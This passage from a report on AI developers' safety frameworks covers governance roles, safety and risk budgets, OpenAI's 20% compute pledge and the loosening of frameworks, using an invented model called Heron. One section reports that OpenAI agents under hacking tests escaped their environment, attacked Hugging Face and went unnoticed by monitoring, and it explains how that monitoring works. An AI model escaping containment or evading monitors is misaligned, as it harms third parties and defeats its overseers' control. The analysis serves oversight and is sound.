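| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | Board oversees compliance but has no stated power over releases |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not stated | Nobody named | Nobody named |

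A risk owner is the manager responsible for a particular risk and for getting problems fixed. If the filters on Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, fail a test, everyone at the company should know who is responsible for fixing them. Microsoft's framework scored highest on this, at 75%, because it delegates the authority to manage risks to designated senior executives. NVIDIA and Anthropic scored 50%, and most of the others scored 10% or less. xAI's framework uses the idea of risk owners, but it doesn't specify who decides whether to release a model, and it allows that the benefits of deploying a model may outweigh the risks a benchmark identified.

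Owners can often stop a release because they belong to the management that approves it. At Meta, a model needs the Chief AI Officer's approval before deployment, and the Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments under that officer's supervision. This arrangement is weak because an executive whose success depends on launching models will find it hard to judge them impartially. A company therefore needs someone with no stake in the launch who can object.

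### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

An executive risk officer is a senior manager whose main job is to see that the company handles its risks properly. The role is rare among AI developers. Eight of the 12 frameworks scored 0% for it, and only Anthropic's scored above 25%. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework doesn't clearly define the officer's duties. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist.

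Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and kept the promise through version 2.2, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Under version 3.2, the officer oversees how the policy is carried out, including whether the work has enough resources. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it when its meaning is unclear, reviews major contracts, receives reports of non-compliance, and approves decisions to develop or deploy models.

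That last power may not be a veto. In version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer made the "ultimate determination" together. The Future of Life Institute reads version 3.2 as giving that determination to the chief executive, although it describes other passages as still having the two approve risk reports jointly. If Heron's developer had the same rules and its officer thought the filters too weak, the officer could refuse to approve the launch, but the chief executive could probably go ahead.

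Directors could still see that the company had launched despite the refusal, because the chief executive and the officer must send the board their decision, the risk report and the feedback from staff. But they would see this only after the decision. Stelling and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the officer's role is to take risks or to challenge those who do, and an officer who helps to make a decision is badly placed to criticise it afterwards. Anthropic has revised the policy again since then, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a version 3.3 from May 2026 and a later 3.4.

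### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI gives the job of challenging management to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee with members from across the company. The group scored 90%, the highest of any advisory committee. The version of the framework that set out the group's powers was still current in June 2026.

Staff first run automated tests that stand in for dangerous abilities, sometimes add deeper investigations such as expert red-teaming, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The group then reads the report and makes a recommendation. It may find that the model has crossed a threshold and needs safeguards, that it hasn't crossed one, or that the evidence is too thin and staff should investigate further.

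If the model needs safeguards, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well each safeguard worked in tests, and what risk remains. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation or decide without the group's participation, so the group can't stop a release. The group's advice makes it harder for executives to say that nobody told them about a danger, which is useful mainly if someone later asks. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. The advisers would then be making the decisions, and OpenAI would need somebody else to challenge them. A less drastic change would be to delay any release the group opposes until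 the board has reviewed it.

Few other developers have a comparable body. G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, general counsel and heads of responsible AI and technology risk. Stelling and colleagues rated this as the only proper management risk committee among the 12 companies. Anthropic asks for comments from staff and sometimes from outsiders but has no standing committee (10%). Google DeepMind allows external deployment only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. On paper this is more power than OpenAI's advisers have, but the Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which body, if any, could use it against executives' wishes.

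### Boards and auditors

A board committee on risk gives directors a regular way to question executives about safety, and directors can overrule a chief executive. Only OpenAI and Naver scored well on this measure, at 90% each. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the leadership, reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

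This makes OpenAI's committee the clearest check on executives at any of the five frontier developers in the table, but it has to act in time. The committee can have a model withdrawn after a bad launch if OpenAI runs it on its own servers, but it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded, or undo the harm if a model had given someone the missing steps for making a pathogen in its first week.

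Anthropic, more unusually, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as a board. The trust is a separate body that receives briefings on risk reports and sees the decisions. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether the board or the trust could veto an ordinary release under version 3.2. But both must explicitly approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. The extra check is sensible because a company in a race will find that argument very tempting. However, the board's clearest power doesn't apply when management wrongly judges the risk to be low without relying on that argument.

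Internal audit is the least developed role. Internal auditors are independent of the managers they review and check whether the company's controls work. They don't normally stop a release, but they could tell the board, for example, that the last three launches went ahead before staff had finished the tests. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 0% for internal audit, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it placed its framework under its existing internal audit, though it didn't make clear whether auditors would examine the risks or only the paperwork.

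A zero means that Amazon's framework gives internal auditors no role, although a company of its size very likely has some. The Future of Life Institute again found no audit function in the newer versions of Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks. Some developers bring in outside reviewers, including Anthropic, which promises a review of its procedures about once a year.

### Channels for staff who see a problem

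Every role described so far depends on accurate information from the people who build and test the models. Suppose an engineer on Heron knows that a colleague left the worst test results out of a report. The risk officer, the advisory committee and the board could all approve the release in good faith because they don't know about the omission. A reporting channel lets the engineer tell someone who can stop the release, ideally anonymously and without fear of being fired.

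Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for their commitments to protect staff who raise concerns. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer go to a member of the board. Version 2.2 of the policy also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and xAI's protections extend to staff who warn government agencies of an imminent threat. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a policy for raising concerns without promising to protect people who used it. California law now requires an anonymous internal reporting channel.

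Whistleblowing commitments are easier than most to compare with behaviour, because employees who suffer retaliation sometimes go public. Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy. The reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies, and they marked Meta down most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a report.

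## Setting a safety budget and a risk budget

A safety budget is money, computing power or staff that a company reserves for safety work. A risk budget is a total amount of accepted risk to be divided among hazards, models or developers. Having one doesn't guarantee the other. A developer could spend heavily on safety and still run too high a risk of helping someone make a pathogen. If its models had very limited capabilities, it could stay well within its risk limits while spending almost nothing on safety.

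AI companies have some experience with safety budgets, much of it from a pledge OpenAI made in 2023. Risk budgets for AI are still mostly theoretical.

### What goes into a safety share

Companies and their critics usually express a safety budget as a share:

safety share = safety resources ÷ total resources

Both terms can stretch a long way. Suppose Heron's developer used 1,000 units of computing power last year, 400 for research and training and 600 for running its models for customers. Out of the 400, it spent 20 on alignment research (work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend) and 20 on testing models for dangerous abilities. Out of the 600, it spent 40 on monitoring customers for misuse. From these invented figures, the company could report any of the following:

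| Counted as safety | Counted as the total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research (20) | All computing (1,000) | 2% |
| Research, testing and monitoring (80) | All computing (1,000) | 8% |
| Research and testing (40) | Research and training (400) | 10% |
| Research, testing and monitoring (80) | Research and training (400) | 20% |

The 2%, 8% and 10% are all accurate. The 20% isn't a true share, because the monitoring took place outside the 400 units, but a press release could easily present it as one.

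Even when the total budget is agreed, people can disagree about what counts as safety work. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests clearly counts. Teaching it to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, and securing its weights against terrorists also protects them from competitors. A strict definition would include only work the company wouldn't have paid for on commercial grounds, but applying it requires guessing what the company would otherwise have done. Counting everything that helps safety is easier, but it lets a company raise its reported safety share by relabelling existing work.

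A company can also freeze the total at a past date, which matters a lot when computing power grows fast. For example, a developer might use one unit of computing power in its first year, triple its use every year, and promise to devote 20% of the first year's amount to safety in each of four years.

| Year | Total computing | Safety computing | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
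| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| All four | 40 | 0.8 | 2% |

The developer has kept its promise exactly, and safety work has received 2% of its computing power. If it had promised 20% of each year's total, safety work would have received 8 units, ten times as much.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The base was fixed, as in the example above, so computing power secured later didn't count. OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing power it had secured or how much of it safety researchers would get each year.

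Computing power was central to the plan. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI expected many of its teams to contribute, and described the new work as an addition to its existing work to make current products such as ChatGPT safer.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. According to his half-dozen anonymous sources, the team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reassessments, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's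 requests even though it was far below 20%. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

No one had settled how to calculate the 20% either. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% of the base in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year and then a large final instalment. In the tripling example, 20% of the base each year comes to 2% of all computing over the period, and 5% each year comes to 0.5%.

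The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so this account is one-sided. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because less than a year of the four had passed and a company that planned to use most of the computing power at the end would have looked much the same. Even so, a company with that plan would have had little reason to disband the team without announcing who would use the computing power instead.

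In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices, asking first whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would keep the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduced, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

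OpenAI has a point about the other teams, since it said in the 2023 announcement that it expected them to contribute. But "safety efforts" is much broader than research on controlling superhuman AI. Under the 2024 wording, filters on ChatGPT could count towards the 20%, although in 2023 OpenAI had listed work on its current products separately. Altman's post also left out "secured to date", so a reader could take it as a promise of 20% of all the computing power OpenAI now has, which would be a far larger commitment than the original.

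The pledge's four years end in July 2027. If OpenAI's computing power has grown anything like the example's, a fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023 is a small share of what it has now, so the company could still easily meet the literal pledge. To let outsiders check, it would have to publish the 2023 total, how much computing power it has used toward the pledge each year, and which work it counted.

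### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI published another 20% figure in August 2026, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by monitoring far more of its own work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a trained model, so this base excludes much of the computing power used to train models and everything OpenAI doesn't monitor.

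Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power and monitors 10 of them. At a rate of 20%, monitoring uses 2 units. If the company later monitors 50 units at the same rate, monitoring uses 10. OpenAI's coverage grew between August and November. In August it required monitoring for training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and for evaluations, whenever its more capable models used tools. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings. The total computing power it uses for monitoring has therefore probably risen, though OpenAI had cautioned in August that the rate varied a lot between workloads.

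The design of the monitoring system also affects its cost. Simple detectors check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more computing power. A manager under pressure to save chips could make the detectors less sensitive so that they pass fewer cases to the investigators. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the system. Because the company bears the cost itself, the spending is more meaningful but also more tempting to cut.

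A company can spend heavily on safety and still leave gaps in its monitoring. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which models used tools. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. A company that reports its safety spending should therefore also report its monitoring coverage, such as the percentage of risky runs it monitors.

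Some of OpenAI's largest sacrifices for safety wouldn't count toward a yearly percentage of computing power spent on safety. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions delayed its work and probably reduced its revenue, but they didn't use computing power on safety. The percentage also wouldn't reflect OpenAI's decision to move safety and alignment work into its new secure research environments first, which gave safety researchers earlier access to a scarce resource.

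Other announcements are even harder to turn into a share. OpenAI has promised to invest "significantly more" in stopping misbehaving models quickly, which could mean almost any amount (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety-related work in 2026. To calculate a share, an outsider would need to know how many engineers the company has, how long the move will last, and how many of the 150 already did similar work.

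The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, specified both an amount and a period when it pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Its earlier $25 billion commitment had no time frame. But much of the $1 billion is for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health. These may be excellent causes, but funding them does not help control OpenAI's own models, so counting them in the company's safety budget would be misleading.

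### The case for a fixed share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, 2024), the best-known proposal for a fixed share, calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike the base OpenAI used in 2023, the research and development budget grows with the company. It excludes the cost of serving customers, so a popular product wouldn't increase the amount a company owed. If Heron's developer applied the rule to computing power alone, it would have to increase the amount allocated to research and testing from 40 of its 400 units to about 133.

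"Ethical use" is a broad category, and a company could meet much of the target through work on privacy or bias while neglecting severe risks. A narrower definition would help, but a company could still meet a fixed share with spending that makes no one safer. The same share would also apply to every developer, although a company that copies last year's models creates less new danger than the company that built them. And a safety team whose budget triples suddenly may run out of good projects or of people able to carry them out.

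OpenAI's experience is evidence against the worry about running out of projects, at least for computing power. Superalignment's whole plan was to turn computing power into research, and it reportedly had ideas it lacked the computing power to try. Hiring is a more serious constraint, because a company can't hire a hundred experienced alignment researchers as easily as it buys chips, and rivals would be bidding for the same people.

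The main argument for a fixed share is that the safety team doesn't have to compete for chips at every quarterly meeting. At any one meeting, a product team with a launch in six weeks will have a better case than a safety team whose work may produce results in three years. The safety team can lose every time without anyone deciding to abandon safety research. This is the same problem as a negative M in Coglianese and Lazer's model, where carrying out the plan costs the firm more than it gains.

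Whether that justifies a third depends on how badly companies underspend when left to themselves, and OpenAI's pledge is only one case. It is better evidence for some minimum for long-term research, which has the weakest commercial appeal, than for any particular number for all safety work. Monitoring and security have less need of a fixed share because a failure there can hurt the company within days. The EU Code requires "appropriate" resources without setting a number, which leaves regulators and companies to argue about the amount.

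### Dividing up an accepted risk

A risk budget divides an overall risk tolerance among the sources of risk. Staff estimate the risk from each source and add up the estimates. If the total exceeds the tolerance, the developer has to strengthen a safeguard or give up an activity.

Stelling and colleagues took their standard for the first step, defining a risk tolerance, from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025). An explicit tolerance lets outsiders dispute the number and notice if it is later loosened. All 12 developers in the study scored below 25% for defining one. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable. Several also judged their risk relative to competitors' models, which would undermine a shared budget because risk could rise at every company without any of them becoming riskier than the others.

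Suppose a government accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes a disaster killing at least a thousand people. Five developers could each cause such a disaster through any of four hazards: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Splitting the accepted risk equally among the 20 combinations of developer and hazard gives each combination 1 in 200,000 per year, and each developer a total of 1 in 50,000.

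Adding the risks is safe even if the hazards are related, because the chance of at least one disaster is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. But each estimate must include the ways other hazards could worsen that one. If thieves stole Heron's weights, for example, they could remove its filters and use it to plan an attack with a pathogen, so the estimate for biological weapons has to allow for theft.

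Without this arithmetic, tolerances that look strict individually can add up to a large total risk. Heron's developer chose 1 in 10,000 for a single scenario. If all five developers chose the same figure for each of the four hazards, the total could reach 1 in 500 per year. The staff of Heron's developer estimated a yearly chance of 1 in 100 without safeguards, so the safeguards would have to cut the risk 2,000-fold to meet the shared budget, instead of a hundredfold to meet the developer's own tolerance.

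### Who divides it, and what happens when a sixth developer arrives?

A company can divide its own risk tolerance among its hazards and models, but nobody currently has the authority to divide a global tolerance among companies. An industry body could propose a division, but its members would be allocating permission to endanger other people and would have an interest in setting a high total. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much. A regulator would have to defend that limit in public, which may be one reason governments have preferred to ask companies for frameworks. It would also have no control over a developer that stayed out of its market.

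Splitting the risk allowance equally among developers is simple but may be wasteful. One developer might be able to cut its cyber risk cheaply, while another could do so only by withdrawing a useful product. Letting them trade allowances would then save money, as it does with some kinds of pollution. But regulators can measure the sulphur coming out of a chimney, while any risk allowance a developer sold would be based only on its own staff's estimates.

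When a sixth developer enters, there are 24 combinations to cover, and the regulator has a few options:

| Response | Yearly limit per developer and hazard | Yearly total with six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the same total again | Falls from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Give the newcomer the existing limit | Stays at 1 in 200,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| Hold back a sixth of the total from the start | 1 in 240,000 before and after | 1 in 10,000 |

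Dividing the total again penalises companies that have done nothing wrong, and some may be unable to comply. For example, a developer that has let people download its weights can't add a safeguard to the copies. Giving the newcomer the full limit is easier for everyone involved, but if the regulator does it for every newcomer, the total no longer limits anything. Holding some of the total back for newcomers seems best, although it gives the first five developers smaller limits from the start and works only until the reserve runs out. Established companies might also lobby for a small reserve to keep competitors out.

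### Can anyone estimate a chance of 1 in 200,000?

Developers can't show from experience that their yearly rate of disasters is below 1 in 200,000. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3 in *n*. Developers would therefore need about 600,000 years of operation without a disaster, added up across developers, and their models would have to stay the same throughout, which they won't.

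The alternative is to break the disaster into steps. For Heron's pathogen scenario, staff might estimate how often someone tries, how likely the safeguards are to miss that person, how likely the model's help is to turn a failed laboratory attempt into a successful one, and how likely the release is to kill a thousand people. They then multiply the four numbers. Tests can inform the estimate for the safeguards, but the others depend heavily on expert judgement. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81. With an estimate of 1 in 200,000, the true risk could then be anywhere from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 16 million.

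The sum also covers only the listed hazards. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A careful regulator would set aside part of the total for hazards nobody has identified yet, though the amount would be close to a guess.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies state how much risk is too much and use that figure to help set their capability thresholds. They would base most release decisions on the capability thresholds, because staff can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. This seems right for now. Risk estimates are too uncertain for a regulator to fine a company whose estimate is 1 in 190,000. But they are good enough to show which step in a scenario contributes most of the risk, and to identify a framework whose safeguards need to cut risk by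 a factor of 2,000 but cut it by perhaps a factor of ten.

### What protects a budget

Superalignment lost its most powerful advocate months before OpenAI disbanded the team. According to Kahn, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and he stopped working at the company after he voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned. Five sources thought the team's shortage of computing power grew worse after that, while another said the team had been short from the start. Either way, the team's share depended on one person's standing with his colleagues. A safety budget needs a named owner whose claim on the resources comes from the job, so that a successor inherits that claim. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes fairly close, since the role includes checking whether the company's safety policy has enough resources.

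The base needs a fixed definition, though the amount should grow with the company. Heron's developer might promise "5% of all chip-hours used for research and training in each calendar quarter", with a list of the work that counts. This wording is much less open to dispute than "20% of compute", and the quarterly period prevents the company from saving the whole amount for a final year that may never come. If new chips make chip-hours a poor measure, the company can change the unit, but it should publish figures in both units for a year so that readers can see whether the change lowered the total.

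Separate reporting reveals a shortfall while there is still time to correct it. The report should show what the company promised, what safety teams received and what they used, with separate lines for research, testing, security and monitoring. Without those lines, a costly new monitoring system could absorb the money for long-term research without changing the total. The report is also more useful if it includes what teams requested, because low use can have different causes. A safety team that uses only 3% because it asked for no more may need better projects or more staff. If it asked for 9% and got 3%, the problem is its allocation, and the board should be told.

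Finally, executives shouldn't be able to divert the resources on their own. Kahn reported that OpenAI's vice-president of research told the team its requests had been denied, and that other senior managers, including the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. These executives were also responsible for the company's other research and products. A better rule would let executives borrow safety chips only with written approval from a board committee and a fixed date for returning them. There will be real emergencies, and a company would probably abandon a rule with no exceptions when the first one occurred.

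A risk budget needs similar protection, but the easiest way to cheat on one is to change an estimate. A team that has used up its allowance for cyberattack risk can add a safeguard, or it can find a reason to believe that attackers are less skilled than it thought. The second is easier and may even be correct, so someone outside the team should approve changes to how risk is estimated, as well as any transfer of allowance from one hazard to another. OpenAI's current arrangements are loose on this kind of review. OpenAI says its judgements about whether a model's combined protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open who decides when a review is necessary.

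## How frameworks are revised, loosened or set aside

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. They often have good reason to, since the 2023 policies covered models that did little except chat. But a company can also revise a commitment because keeping it has become expensive, and outsiders may be unable to tell the two kinds of revision apart.

### How wording loses force

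xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which allowed a comparison clause by clause. The table draws on xAI's versions of February and August 2025 and on versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A duty became an option | xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
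| A duty became an option | Google DeepMind would update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| A number became a description | Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research: acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Named bodies became an "appropriate" one | Three named councils at Google | An "appropriate governance function" |
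| Competitors entered the calculation | Google DeepMind had no such provision | It can cite how little risk a model adds relative to competitors' when it justifies a release |

Waiting a week to warn the police about a threat would have broken xAI's February promise, but it would not break the August version, which changed "immediately" to "may". xAI also dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI may show vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. Red teams can find holes by attacking a filter that they would miss by reading about it.

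Google DeepMind's new threshold for AI research is vaguer than the old one, and the difference could matter a lot. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 points a year on some index from 2020 to 2024 and at 15 points a year after that. Under version 2.0, an acceleration to 20 points a year would be a clear warning, because it is double the 2020 to 2024 rate. Under version 3.0, the company could treat the recent 15 points as the historical rate, which would put a doubling at 30. It could also decide that "substantially", the word used in version 3.0, means something other than a doubling.

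Vaguer wording may sometimes be an improvement. For biological and similar weapons, version 2.0 mentioned particular outputs, such as scientific protocols with both peaceful and harmful uses. The test in version 3.0 is how much the model helps someone in a reference scenario, which is arguably closer to what matters. Stelling and colleagues also accept that a company might improve its internal practice while simplifying the public document. But neither company explained its changes in a way outsiders could check.

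A company can also delete a commitment, and someone who reads only the new version would not know. In its original framework, OpenAI included a workstream for finding new categories of risk and conceded that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". When Stelling and colleagues scored the framework that replaced it, most companies, including OpenAI, had little or nothing on unknown risks.

In June 2026, the xAI framework that the Future of Life Institute examined was still the August 2025 version, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework still did not name a body to decide on releases.

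### Promises that depend on competitors

Several developers assess their risk relative to other companies' risk. In the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, and an equally capable rival are released in the same week. An attacker could use either, so neither uniquely enables the attack, and both could stay below a threshold that each would have crossed alone.

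Small allowances can also add up. If two developers take turns releasing models and each accepts 10% more risk than the other's last release, the risk more than doubles after eight releases (1.1^8 is about 2.14), even though no single decision looks reckless. The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, and a company can't resolve the two of them by acting alone.

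Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

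The last condition prevents the compounding in the example, because OpenAI could move towards the rival's level of risk but not past it. It protects the public less if the rival has hardly any safeguards, since OpenAI could then cut its own substantially and still have stronger ones than the rival. The public would then depend on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

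### Anthropic gives up its general promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". If Heron had been Anthropic's model and its safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to wait, whatever its rivals did.

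The default under this rule was to stop, but Anthropic could loosen it. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would therefore be small. The board could also amend the policy at any time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if its competitors do not. For example, if a model could help an expert-backed team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect the model against even well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to apply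 protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

The new policy also added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals on which Anthropic grades itself, though they are "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the remaining danger from its models and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.

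An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a duty to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
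- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.

Neither duty applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. One developer with poor safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from the second duty, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

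### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In the explanation it published with version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the old policy had worked in some respects. Having to meet the company's own standard had pushed staff to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost.

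Anthropic had expected the thresholds to settle arguments about whether its models were dangerous, but they didn't. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic could apply safeguards as a precaution in this "zone of ambiguity", but it had a weak case for persuading anyone else to do the same.

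Anthropic also thought that some future requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

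The main argument for the change is that one company's pause might make the world less safe. Suppose each user of a rival's model adds three times as much risk as each user of Heron. If Heron's developer withdraws it, total risk falls only if fewer than a third of its users switch to the rival. Nobody knows the real figures, but the argument is sound for a model with close substitutes. It is much weaker for a model far ahead of the field, because users have nothing equivalent to switch to. Anthropic's decision to keep the duty to delay when it has a clear lead is therefore sensible.

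The calculation leaves out how a release affects rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's effort to stay at the frontier pushes other companies to race as well, and that even the standards Anthropic wants them to copy are "woefully inadequate". If Anthropic is partly responsible for how fast its competitors move, comparing its models with theirs understates the harm.

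GovAI was more sympathetic. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow. It welcomed the new reports, but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without replacing them with anything comparable.

GovAI is right that a weak promise is better than a strong one the developer doesn't mean to keep. But Anthropic changed its rule before the rule had forced a choice. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others pressed ahead, had "not yet arisen". So nobody can know whether the old commitment would have held. The episode is evidence that a developer can drop a voluntary promise because it expects keeping it to become difficult, even if it hasn't yet.

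### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next four and a half months. Some changes tightened it. For example, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

Other changes are hard to classify as tightening or loosening. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. Version 3.3 raised the bar for capability by requiring that the model be able to replace a scarce specialist so well that a well-funded team could carry out the whole project without recruiting one. But it lowered the bar for the weapon's severity, which now has to be only comparable to COVID-19 rather than far worse. A model could therefore cross either version of the threshold without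 crossing the other.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed twice. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling overall progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified overall progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates the difference with a normal year in which computing power and efficiency each triple, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, a gain of about 81-fold.

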